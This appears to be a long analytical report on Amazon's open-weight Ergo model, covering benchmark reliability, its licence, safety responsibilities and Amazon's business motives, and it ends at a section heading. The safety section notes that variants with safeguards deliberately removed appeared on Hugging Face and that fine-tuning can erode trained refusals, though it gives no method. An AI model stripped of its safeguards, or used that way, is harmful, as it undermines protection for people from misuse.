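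On Ultra Long Horizon, Ergo solves about one task in five and Fable 5.2 solves nearly three in four. Giving Ergo five attempts at each task wouldn't close the gap. If each attempt had an independent 20.5 per cent chance of success, Ergo would solve 68 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.795⁵), which is still below Fable 5.2's result on one attempt. The real figure would probably be lower, because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons. The public benchmark FrontierSWE v2 shows a similar gap on long projects, which makes Amazon's private result easier to believe.

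### How many tasks a lead needs

Amazon's results table gives no task counts or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of Ergo's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is luck. If all attempts counted equally, Amazon must have made at least 118 attempts at Ultra Long Horizon with Beam, because Beam scored 0.8 per cent and even one success in fewer attempts would round to 0.9 per cent or more. These could have been single attempts at 118 tasks or five attempts at each of 24.

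The number of tasks matters more, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. If two models with pass rates p₁ and p₂ each try n tasks once, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Ergo leads Kimi by 6.8 points on AI SWE. The margin of error for that difference is 13.4 points with 100 tasks and 6.7 with 400, so AI SWE would need about 400 tasks to make the lead convincing. It would probably need somewhat fewer, because both models attempt the same tasks, which removes some of the chance variation.

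Tests of very long tasks are usually small. If Ultra Long Horizon had only 34 tasks, like FrontierSWE v2, Ergo's 7.4-point lead over Kimi would amount to two or three tasks. Ergo leads Kimi on all three parts of the benchmark, which is better evidence than a lead on any one part. Its 19.9-point deficit against Opus 5.5 on AI SWE is much less likely to be due to chance, since it would exceed the margin of error even with 40 tasks.

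### Why developers keep test tasks private

A benchmark's answers can easily end up in a model's training data, because developers collect much of that data from the web, where people post benchmark tasks, solutions and discussions of them. When a task comes from an open-source project, the original programmer's solution may be in the project's public history. If a model can solve half of all unfamiliar tasks but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 60 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) instead of 50.

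Developers can search their training text for test tasks and delete them, but the search may miss a translation or a blog post that paraphrases the solution. Keeping the tasks private is safer. Amazon's internal work is a good source of private tasks, since other companies are unlikely to have trained on it either.

Because the benchmark is private, outsiders can't inspect the tasks, repeat the runs or check whether the grader rejects correct solutions, a fault that Datacurve found in older coding tests. According to EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, developers rarely publish the details needed to interpret or reproduce a score, including the prompts, the model's settings, the harness version and who ran the test.

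A developer can keep tasks private and still explain how it made them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task, and that a Cognition researcher reviewed them all. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside evaluator, runs FrontierCode 2.0 in its own harness and gives each model three attempts at the 132 tasks. A similar arrangement for FMR-Bench would keep its tasks out of training data while letting outsiders test Ergo.

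### What "held-out" covers

Amazon says it kept the data from the FMR-Bench tasks out of training. If so, Ergo could not have memorised the answers, but it could still have an advantage over its competitors in two ways.

Ergo's lead over Kimi on Amazon's private benchmark may partly reflect familiarity with the kind of work being tested. Amazon could have trained Ergo on other work from the same businesses, with the same internal tools and coding habits, without using any data from the test. That would be a sensible way to make the model useful to customers with similar work, but customers with different work should then expect a smaller lead. Outsiders would have trouble finding out how much Amazon material Ergo learned from. For Amazon's earlier Nova models, Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* notes that the company named the New York Times as a source of licensed data without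 making clear whether it was the only one.

The other is selection. Developers train many versions of a model and compare them before choosing one to release. If 20 versions are equally good and chance typically moves a test score by 3 points, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points above their true level on average. The chosen version's score is then inflated even though no task has entered the training data. A team can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another set that it has not used before.

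There is no direct evidence that Amazon gained from either, but Kimi's results are a reason to consider the possibility. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's table and loses on all three parts of FMR-Bench. Leaked answers could have raised Kimi's public scores, or Ergo could be better suited to Amazon's kind of work. Comparing DeepSWE with AI SWE slightly supports the second explanation. Kimi scores 19.3 points lower on AI SWE than on DeepSWE, which isn't unusual, since Opus 4.8 drops by the same amount and GLM 5.3 by more. Ergo drops by only 8.8 points. However, the newest closed models score higher on AI SWE than on DeepSWE, so a small drop may also indicate a stronger model.

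FMR-Bench is still useful. Three closed models beat Ergo on every part of it, so any advantage Ergo had on Amazon's own benchmark was too small to put it ahead of them. The scores are good evidence that Ergo trails those models on Amazon's own work, but weaker evidence that it is the best open-weight model for work outside Amazon.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. In the current version, released in October, 60 per cent of the index depends on private tasks or unpublished answers. Ergo scores 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to a report in The Register that Gupta cites. Kimi still leads by nine points, though its lead should have shrunk on an index like this if leaked answers were the main reason for its public results.

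The index isn't a direct check on FMR-Bench, though, because half of it has little to do with Ergo's purpose. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. Ergo could lose many points on research physics and still be a good choice for repairing software. The tests range in size from 40 physics questions to 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge. Kimi leads by only 3.3 points on AutomationBench-AA, which could be due to chance.

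When Artificial Analysis launched this version, Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper closed model from Anthropic, scored 36. The best models with downloadable weights at the time, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32. Ergo's 38 is clearly better than the score of any model available for download in October, but it is closer to Haiku 5.5's score than to those of the leading closed models. Gupta gives no margin of error, so the two-point lead over Haiku 5.5 may not reflect a real difference.

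Private tests on an organisation's own work can also be harsher than Amazon's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks differ from Amazon's, but any pass rate depends on how demanding the grader is.

### Arena rankings

An arena ranks models by how well they do what users ask, instead of using a fixed set of tasks. Agent Arena combines users' experience with data on whether the agents completed their tasks, drawn from millions of sessions. Ergo scored 1,108 points there on 4 December, EconoTimes reports. It ranked fourth among the open models Agent Arena tracks and 32nd overall, so 28 closed entries ranked higher. Ergo was third in the work, coding and steering categories, presumably among open models only.

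Users submit real problems, which no developer could collect in full beforehand. But they choose which tasks to submit, and the typical one seems to be much smaller than Amazon's. The median cost of a task with Ergo was $0.28, about a fifth of the average on AI SWE. Some of that difference is because a few very expensive tasks raise an average more than a median.

Ergo's four-point lead over Inkling 2 Small, the next American open-weight model, may mean very little. Many arenas use the Elo scale, on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

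1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 4, this is 50.6 per cent, so Ergo would win 506 of every 1,000 comparisons with Inkling. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take about 29,000 direct comparisons. Agent Arena also counts completed tasks, so its points may not convert exactly this way, but four points out of 1,100 is a small difference on any similar scale.

Ergo's results were still pending on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026), so the score reported on 4 December was based on at most three days of use. Only a small part of the index's millions of sessions can have involved Ergo. The report gives no margin of error, and a few more days of data could reverse the order of the two models.

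Ergo was also entered in Text Arena, for general conversation, and Code Arena: WebDev, for building web pages. EconoTimes had no scores from either on 1 December. Three days later it reported that Inkling 2 Small was ahead of Ergo in general chat, without saying by how much. The result fits Amazon's focus on coding and business tasks.

### A hands-on test in Japanese

A few hours after the launch, はしもと (2026), a Japanese developer writing under a pseudonym, compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models on Bedrock. Each model answered 40 original questions in Japanese twice. The questions tested skills such as factual recall, arithmetic, coding and following instructions. Ergo answered 78 out of 80 correctly and tied for third. Kimi K3.1 came first with 80.

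Hashimoto found that the difference, a single question counted twice, was not statistically significant. Because each question appeared twice, treating the sample as 40 questions is safer than treating it as 80. With 40 questions, the 95 per cent range for Ergo's success rate is about 87 to nearly 100 per cent. The questions were also too easy to separate the best models, since a model can't score higher than 80 out of 80.

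The most useful finding was that Ergo used the wrong language in two answers, a fault that is hard to see from the total score. It answered one Japanese question entirely in Chinese, and another answer contained Korean words. Two incidents aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. Amazon lists only English as the model's language on Hugging Face, so customers who work in other languages have reason to check for this fault before relying on the model.

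はしもと also measured Ergo's speed at about 290 tokens per second, including its reasoning. This was roughly as fast as Kimi K3.1 but slower than the 400 that Amazon advertises. With long texts, the first data took about 12 seconds to arrive, because the service returned nothing while the model was reasoning. These measurements come from one user on launch day, when demand may have been unusual.

Results from Bedrock may not apply to other hosts either. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, discussed an earlier comparison in which Artificial Analysis ran the same open-weight model on different hosts. Several hosts scored 93.3 per cent, while Amazon scored 83.3 and a company that specialises in compressed models scored 36.7. Most of the top-scoring hosts seemed to be using the latest version of vLLM. The gap between hosts was far larger than Ergo's lead over Kimi on any part of FMR-Bench,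 so an outside test of Ergo is much more informative if it names the host and the format of the weights.

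## What the licence permits and who is responsible for safety

The Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License lets people run, change and sell Ergo without paying Amazon. The main exception is that larger companies need a separate agreement to sell access to the model as a service. An acceptable-use policy in the same document bans some uses for everyone. Responsibility for safety depends on where the model runs, because Amazon can monitor Ergo on Bedrock but not on other companies' computers.

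### The licence clause by clause

Amazon publishes the licence next to the weights on Hugging Face. Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) explains the licence's terms to German software teams, and KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* summarises Amazon's answers to common questions about it. The main permissions are listed below, and the acceptable-use policy applies to all of them.

| Activity | Free of charge? | Further condition |
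|---|---|---|
| Running Ergo for internal work or research | Yes | None |
| Building Ergo into a commercial product | Yes | None |
| Fine-tuning or modifying Ergo | Yes | No deliberate circumvention of its safeguards |
| Passing on or selling copies | Yes | The licence must come with every copy |
| Selling hosted access, with revenue up to $20 million | Yes | None |
| Selling hosted access, with revenue above $20 million | Depends on the agreement | Separate written agreement with Amazon |

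A company sells hosted access when it runs the model and customers send it their own prompts through an API, which lets other programs connect to the model. The $20 million threshold applies to the total revenue of the company and its affiliates, from all sources. A supermarket group with $1 billion in sales can use Ergo in its own customer-support chat without an agreement. It would need an agreement if it also sold its suppliers access to the model, even if those sales brought in only a few thousand dollars.

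The threshold applies to any 12 consecutive months. For example, a host might earn $3 million in the first half of 2027, $12 million in each of the next two half-years, and $3 million in the second half of 2028. It would need an agreement because it earned $24 million between July 2027 and June 2028, even though it earned only $15 million in each calendar year.

The rule applies to hosting, so a large company apparently wouldn't need to ask Amazon before selling a fine-tuned copy of Ergo for customers to run on their own servers. It could also sell the copy under its own brand, since Cornelißen finds no duty to credit Amazon. The buyer would still learn where the model came from, because the licence has to come with the copy, but someone who only used a product built on Ergo might never find out.

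The licence has no rule on using Ergo's output to train other models, according to Cornelißen. By contrast, Meta's original licence for Llama 2 banned the use of its output to improve other AI models, and Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models has a similar rule, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Such bans protect the maker from competitors, who could use its model to write thousands of worked examples and train a smaller model on them. Amazon has no specific clause against doing this with a downloaded copy of Ergo.

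The licence forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text, which can include personal details or copyrighted work, and a determined user can extract some of them. The ban protects the people and companies whose details or work appear in that text, but it could also deter researchers from measuring how much Ergo has memorised.

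Cornelißen doesn't discuss patents or termination, and a company should check both in the licence before it builds a product on Ergo. Permission to copy a file doesn't necessarily include permission to use a patented method that the file depends on. Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, also grants a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the same software. A company that lost its licence after a breach would have to remove the model from its products, though some licences allow time to correct the breach first.

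Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, Amazon Media EU. Cornelißen reports that the licence doesn't specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute, so the two sides might have to settle both questions before addressing the dispute itself.

### The acceptable-use policy

The policy bans abuses such as fraud and attacks on other people's computer systems. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, it requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users. A bank could use Ergo to draft an assessment of a loan application, for instance, but a person would have to supervise the process.

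Amazon also states that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for high-risk uses under Article 6 of the European Union's AI Act, such as screening job applicants. Cornelißen concludes that a company building a system for these uses would carry the risk alone. Ergo is not meant for people under 18. Teachers can use it to prepare an interactive demonstration, but a school that gave pupils direct access would go beyond what Amazon intends.

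The rules on changing the model's safety behaviour are less clear. According to KBY Technologies, Amazon permits fine-tuning of that behaviour for purposes such as content moderation. This exception is reasonable because a model that refuses to discuss threats or abuse can't sort them from harmless messages. Cornelißen says the licence bans deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards. KBY Technologies' version is more puzzling. It says the ban covers circumventing safety alignment "that Amazon disabled", and asks who would decide what that includes. KBY Technologies regards the clause as a statement of intent, since Amazon can't see what a customer does to a private copy.

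### Why the licence is not open source

A licence that bans certain uses is not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's definitions, for ordinary software and for AI, rule out any restriction on what people use a system for, even restrictions most people would support, such as those in Ergo's policy. The hosting threshold is a second obstacle to open-source status because it treats one group of commercial users differently from the rest.

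A practical argument for such a strict standard is that software often combines hundreds of components from different authors. If each came with its own list of banned uses, a developer would have to check every list and watch for changes in later versions. Supporters of the standard would rely on the law to punish fraud and hacking, which are crimes whatever the licence says.

The argument for a policy is that a company which releases a powerful model should be able to object to harmful uses that the law doesn't clearly cover. The policy's effect will probably be uneven, because a bank with a legal department will follow it to avoid losing the right to use the model, while a fraudster who is already risking prison has little reason to care about a licence.

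### The licences of competing models

Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Nvidia have all released models on terms looser than Ergo's in some respects. Their terms can change between releases, so only the licence files that come with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra establish the terms for those models. The companies' other licences still show the range of approaches.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified version of the MIT licence, an open-source licence that permits almost anything if the copyright notice stays in place. Moonshot added one condition, that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Amazon's threshold is also $20 million, but over 12 months instead of one, and a host that crosses it has to negotiate rather than display a name.

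Z.ai released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, two predecessors of GLM 5.3, under standard permissive licences, according to IntuitionLabs. A cloud company of any size could host the models under such licences without asking for permission.

Nvidia's licences vary between Nemotron releases. Its Open Model Agreement, from April 2026, permits commercial use and modified versions, but requires slightly more documentation than Amazon's licence. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and, if they publish a modified version's source, keep the existing copyright, patent and attribution notices. If the original comes with a notice file, a modified version must also state that Nvidia licensed the work.

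Some makers are much stricter than Amazon. Mistral, a French company, released its Mistral 3 models under Apache 2.0, but it has released others under a licence that bars anyone, whatever their revenue, from supplying them commercially without separate permission. Tencent's Hunyuan licence doesn't cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so a company there could download Hunyuan as easily as Ergo but would have no right to use it.

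### The debate over charging large users

In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host on a podcast about open models, calls Ergo's licence a "revenue-sharing license" and says such licences are becoming more common. Cornelißen and KBY Technologies mention only a separate agreement and give no percentage. Amazon could therefore ask a host for a share of its revenue, a fixed fee, or something else, such as a commitment to use Amazon's chips.

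Makers have reason to want a payment, because a host that spent nothing on training can sell the same model for less than the company that built it. Two days after the release, InferenceNet was already charging 10 per cent less than Bedrock for Ergo. If hosts keep most of the income, the maker has less reason to pay for the next model. Lambert says it is crucial to find out whether developers think revenue sharing is working for them, because the answer bears on whether models released this way will last.

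Liquid AI's *LFM License* applies the same reasoning more strictly. It is based on Apache 2.0 but ends the right to commercial use once a company's annual revenue exceeds $10 million. The company says it wants to encourage research and free projects, even ones with many users, while still being able to charge large businesses. A manufacturer with $50 million in revenue that used a model only for its own paperwork would need a paid licence from Liquid AI but not from Amazon.

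The main objection is that a charge on hosts weakens the competition that makes open weights attractive to customers. If a host makes 15 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue from Ergo, paying Amazon 10 per cent of that revenue would take two-thirds of the profit. The host would probably raise its price or promote a model with a permissive licence instead. Amazon also competes with these hosts through Bedrock. Companies such as Microsoft and Google, which are far above the threshold, would have to ask a rival for permission before selling access to Ergo, and they might have to reveal how much they sold.

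The early evidence is inconclusive. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* listed six outside companies selling access by 3 December, so the rule did not stop competition from starting. To comply, each company had to be below the threshold or have an agreement, and the price listings don't show which. A better test will be whether any large cloud company offers Ergo, and at what price. Customers who run Ergo only for themselves are outside the dispute, but they too would lose if fewer companies hosted the model and prices rose.

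### Who is responsible for what

Someone who downloads Ergo's weights is bound by the open-weights licence and has more duties than a Bedrock customer, who uses the model under AWS's ordinary customer agreement and service terms.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Another company's service | A customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contract | AWS's terms | The host's terms | The Ergo licence |
| Who can detect misuse | Amazon | The host | The customer |
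| Who can cut off a user | Amazon | The host | The customer |

AWS says it doesn't keep Bedrock customers' prompts or Ergo's answers, and that its staff can't read them, subject to automated abuse detection. It also says it doesn't train models on them. Software can check a request during processing without a person seeing the text. But the promise of privacy probably limits what such checks can find. If someone splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests over several weeks, a system that keeps no history will have trouble connecting them.

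KBY Technologies reports that AWS also extends its indemnity to Ergo's output. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain legal claims from other people, typically claims that a model's output infringes their copyright.

Millward reports that customers who download, fine-tune or host Ergo themselves are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their own deployments. According to AWS, this includes protecting data while the model is running and having suitable operational controls. For example, an insurance company that ran Ergo as an agent would have to decide which files and programs the model could access, test how it responded to misleading instructions in documents, keep records of its actions, and give someone the power to stop it. Fine-tuning adds to this work because it can change the model's behaviour in areas the new training data didn't cover. Any tests Amazon ran before release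 apply only to the original weights.

Customers who use Bedrock still have some of these duties. In its documentation for Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's closed models, AWS recommends that customers test the service on their own content for each purpose. Amazon can check whether a request is abusive, but it doesn't know whether Ergo has correctly summarised a particular company's contracts.

In Bedrock's European regions, Ergo is available only through global routing, which can send a request to data centres anywhere in the world. A company whose data must stay in the European Union therefore has to find another host there or run the model itself. If it runs the model itself, it also takes on the safety work.

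Amazon retains some power over copies that customers run on servers rented from AWS. An earlier version of the AWS service terms makes customers responsible for following the licences of the software they run. It also lets AWS ask for content that breaks its agreement to be removed or made inaccessible. Amazon would first have to find out about the copy, and this power doesn't cover copies run outside its own cloud.

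### Why Amazon cannot recall the weights

A model's weights are ordinary files. Anyone who has downloaded them can run them offline and make exact copies, and Amazon cannot disable them remotely. If Amazon deleted the files from Hugging Face, existing copies would remain. If it released a safer version, nobody would have to install it. Someone whose licence was ended would lose the right to use Ergo but could still run it.

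The maker of a closed model has more options after a mistake. If users find a way to get dangerous instructions from it, the company can add a filter the same day, retrain the model or close the accounts involved. Amazon can do all this on Bedrock, but someone whose account it closes can still run a downloaded copy. AWS says Ergo isn't available in China, according to KBY Technologies, but Amazon can enforce that directly only on its own service.

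The safeguards inside the model don't reliably last. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and that behaviour is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so further training can weaken it. Cornelißen reported on 2 December, one day after the release, that variants with the safeguards deliberately circumvented were already circulating on Hugging Face. Using them breaks the licence. Hugging Face could remove them from its own site, but not from anywhere else.

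Other developers can also make a released model more capable by fine-tuning it for a new field, connecting it to better tools or writing a better harness. A safety assessment for an open-weight model therefore has to account for what skilled people could turn it into over several years, while the maker of a closed model can repeat its assessment and change the service.

### Amazon's safety framework and documentation

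Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. In a report on its AI practices published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Amazon says the framework sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for the main categories of risk, which are offensive cyber operations, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For weapons, the threshold is roughly the point at which a model could help a non-expert produce and use one.

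Amazon says it tests models against these thresholds using "maximal capability assessments", which are meant to show the most a model can do. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon promises to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying it. The framework should apply to Ergo, which Amazon calls a "frontier open-weights model" in its announcement.

Open weights make the second step of the framework much harder to satisfy. On Bedrock, Amazon can use filters and monitoring to protect a model that exceeds a threshold. A downloaded copy has only the safeguards trained into its weights, and people can remove them. A convincing case for releasing Ergo under the framework would therefore have to show that the model stays below every threshold even without its safeguards.

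Amazon published a model card, a document describing a model and its limits, on Hugging Face, and AWS published another for Bedrock. Cornelißen lists both as sources, but neither Cornelißen nor Millward reports results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Both wrote for business readers and could easily have left such results out, so the omission is weak evidence about what Amazon tested. Amazon's detailed 2025 report on its closed model Nova Premier described automated tests, attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help, and studies of how much the model improved people's performance. Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release under the framework. A comparable report on Ergo would also need results for a version with its refusals removed.

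Ergo's benchmark scores can't replace such tests because they measure useful work. The closest to a safety result is the AutomationBench-AA score, which penalises guardrail violations but doesn't separate them from ordinary failures. It also concerns accidents during honest work, while the framework is mainly about deliberate misuse.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if it has released the weights. Pretraining Ergo takes about 3.3 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, so pretraining alone would reach the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens, 50% more than Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ergo could be above or below the threshold, especially as post-training also counts.

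### Whether releasing Ergo was prudent

Less than three months before the release, an Amazon spokesperson said that companies should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). The spokesperson rejected the idea of having to choose between progress and safety, and Amazon did not call for the industry to slow down.

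The best argument for the release is that it added little to what people could already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's table, including the one for scientific work (35.7 to 21.3). If Amazon had kept Ergo private, someone looking for a capable model that no company monitors could have used Kimi. Ergo also needs a server that rents for about $29 an hour, which rules out most casual misuse but would not stop an organised group.

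Open weights also have safety benefits. Researchers outside Amazon can examine how Ergo works internally, repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model and test defences on it. They can do much less with a closed model, whose maker may change it during a study. The acceptable-use policy limits this benefit somewhat, because it appears to forbid circumventing Ergo's safeguards, even for a researcher who wants to know what the model can do without them. An explicit exception for safety testing would fix this with little downside for Amazon.

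A critic could reply that every company can make the argument from Kimi. Each company could cite the last release as the reason its own is harmless, and the abilities available to everyone would keep rising without anyone having decided that they should. The argument also depends on Kimi being at least as useful as Ergo for the harmful task, which the public benchmarks don't test. Ergo does better than Kimi on all three parts of Amazon's private benchmark, so it may be the stronger model for some kinds of work. It is also cheaper to host than the earlier Kimi K3.

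Ergo is designed to complete long programming tasks without supervision, and many of the skills involved are also useful for breaking into computer systems. An agent that can read a large program, find a fault and check its own repair can already do part of what is needed to find faults that an attacker could exploit. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software first, but they have to install the repairs on every system, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired system to get in.

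Comparisons with closed models don't settle the question either. Ergo roughly matches Fable 5 on two demanding benchmarks, and Anthropic had been selling access to Fable 5 for nearly six months. But Anthropic can watch for misuse and withdraw access, so six months without a disaster would be only limited evidence that a model of similar ability is safe without those controls.

The disagreement is largely about whether Ergo, with its safeguards removed and with good tools, gives an attacker more help than Kimi does. If it doesn't, the release added little immediate danger, and the benefits to customers and researchers are a good reason for it. If Ergo gives substantially more help with even one serious kind of attack, the acceptable-use policy and Bedrock's monitoring would do little to prevent it. Outsiders can now run that comparison, but only Amazon could have run it before the release,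 when the result could still have changed the decision.

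## Why Amazon built a model for businesses and gave it away

Amazon says it released Ergo's weights because customers wanted a good open model that they could control. A free model can also make money for Amazon, which sells the computing power needed to run it. Most of this commercial explanation comes from analysts or follows from what Amazon's executives have said about the wider business.

### From Nova to Ergo

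Amazon launched Nova, a family of closed models, in December 2024. Fortune (2024) asked Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), why the company had not turned to Anthropic for new models. He cited urgent needs inside Amazon, especially for video. Prime Video wanted recaps of past seasons, and the advertising business wanted to generate videos. As far as he knew, Anthropic didn't offer video generation.

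A year later, Amazon announced four more Nova models and two services. Nova Act is for building agents that operate websites, and Nova Forge lets a company make its own version of a Nova model. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) described this as Amazon's attempt to be more than a low-cost cloud for other companies' models. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Axios that customers kept asking for a model that "actually just understands my data". Reddit, Sony and Booking.com were among the first to use Nova Forge.

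Companies usually customise a model by fine-tuning the finished version. Nova Forge also provides checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training. Amazon says customers can mix their own data with its training data at every stage. This helps because a model trained only on one company's documents can lose some of its general ability. Customers can then run the result on Bedrock.

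In December 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Peter DeSantis in charge of a new organisation for AI models, chips and quantum computing. DeSantis had led Amazon's purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. In a memo to staff that Amazon published, Jassy cited the advantages of optimising models, chips and cloud software together. Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of the robotics company Covariant, took over the team that builds the base model, now known as FMR. Prasad left at the end of the year. The timing of these changes fits Amazon's statement that it built Ergo's training infrastructure in 11 months.

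Amazon then closed its AGI Lab and eliminated jobs, and in July 2026 Business Insider reported that the company was moving resources from most of the Nova line to one new model from FMR. Constantin's *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (2026) calls the closures and job cuts a retreat and the new model a single, bigger bet. AWS had scheduled the high-end Nova Premier for retirement on 14 September, and the image generator Canvas and video generator Reel on 30 September, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Amazon reportedly kept working on the cheaper Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Sonic, Nova Forge and Nova Act.

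Prasad's argument from 2024 therefore doesn't explain Ergo. Amazon was retiring its video generator by the time it finished Ergo, which handles only text. Prime Video's recaps don't depend on Ergo either, because Amazon still offers Nova Pro, which accepts video as input.

### Whether Amazon has caught up

In June 2026, DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding workloads. He said he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

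Ergo came out five and a half months later. It would have met DeSantis's goal in June, since it roughly matches Fable 5, which Anthropic had released eight days before the interview. But closed models have improved a great deal since. On Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon test, which comes closest to the demanding workloads he had in mind, Ergo solves nearly three times as many tasks as GPT-5.5, which was available in June, but only about a third as many as Opus 5.5.

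Amazon has therefore caught up on shorter coding tasks and office automation but not on the longest projects, though DeSantis's year runs until June 2027. In *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy told Herrera that Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency.

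### How a free model can earn money

Amazon earns money from Ergo most directly through Bedrock, its hosting service. Few companies could keep a server busy enough for self-hosting to save money, so most customers are likely to use a hosting service. The free download may even help Amazon sell Bedrock, because customers take less risk in starting if they know they can leave. Some customers who run Ergo themselves will rent the servers from AWS.

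The income from Bedrock could still be small by Amazon's standards. The coding task in the earlier example, with 17 calls to the model, cost $0.41, so a million such tasks a day would bring in about $150 million a year. Jassy said in October that AWS's AI business was earning at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview. Adding a tenth to that would take about 17 million such tasks a day. According to Gillin, DeSantis said in his keynote that Ergo's price "isn't a promotion", which suggests that Amazon expects the price to cover its costs.

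Ergo can also create demand for Amazon's Trainium chips. In the October interview, Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell. At one end are AI laboratories, which buy enormous amounts of computing, and at the other are businesses with cost-saving projects such as automated customer service. The bar between them is the software companies run every day, most of which doesn't yet use AI. Jassy expects nearly all of it to use AI within five to seven years, but says inference is still "an order of magnitude too expensive".

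Better chips alone won't reduce the cost by an order of magnitude, or 90 per cent. Jassy puts Trainium's advantage in price-performance at 30 to 40 per cent. If a chip does 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work per dollar, the same work costs 23 to 29 per cent less. A cheaper model makes a bigger difference. The example task costs 81 per cent less with Ergo than with Opus 5.5, a figure that includes whatever Amazon saves by using Trainium.

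Selling Ergo by the token also removes an obstacle to using Amazon's chips. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, so customers may hesitate to move it to other hardware. Garman has said that switching to Trainium takes one line of code in PyTorch, a common AI framework, according to The Enterprise AI Show's *The Super Bowl of Cloud* (2026), the notes to a podcast about the conference. Bedrock customers don't have to change that line, because Amazon chooses the chip.

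For now, a shortage of computing capacity limits how much Amazon can gain this way. Jassy said Amazon had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of 2027's and much of 2028's, apart from some it always holds back for pay-as-you-go customers. In 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he also said that AI laboratories would pay very high premiums for power and chips, but that Amazon wouldn't displace long-standing customers to serve them. A chip running Ergo can't serve a laboratory at the same time, so Ergo may bring in little extra money until Amazon has more chips.

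The case for Ergo is stronger over a longer period. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026. Jassy says most server contracts run for five years and usually break even after three. If the laboratories' demand slowed in that time, a popular model for businesses would help keep the servers in use. This is an inference from figures Jassy gave in an interview before Amazon released Ergo.

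Amazon can also earn money from customised versions. Herrera reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, urged companies on X to "Fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products". Fine-tuning and running a model of this size both take a lot of computing, which AWS can sell. Amazon is also investing $1 billion in a unit that helps customers put AI into everyday use, according to eWeek. But a company can take its customised Ergo to another host, so Amazon has to keep these customers through price and convenience.

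Ergo may also improve Amazon's bargaining position with the companies whose models it sells. If one of them asked for better terms, Amazon could steer some customers to Ergo, just as a supermarket with its own brand of cereal can more easily resist a price rise from a famous brand. Gualtieri notes that Amazon often makes its own versions of services that it offers customers. eWeek reports that Microsoft has been replacing outside AI models with its own to cut costs and rely less on partners.

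This motive is also an inference, and Ergo's scores limit the leverage it could give Amazon. Amazon could credibly threaten to move routine coding or office automation away from a closed model, but not very long projects.

### Keeping control of prompts and data

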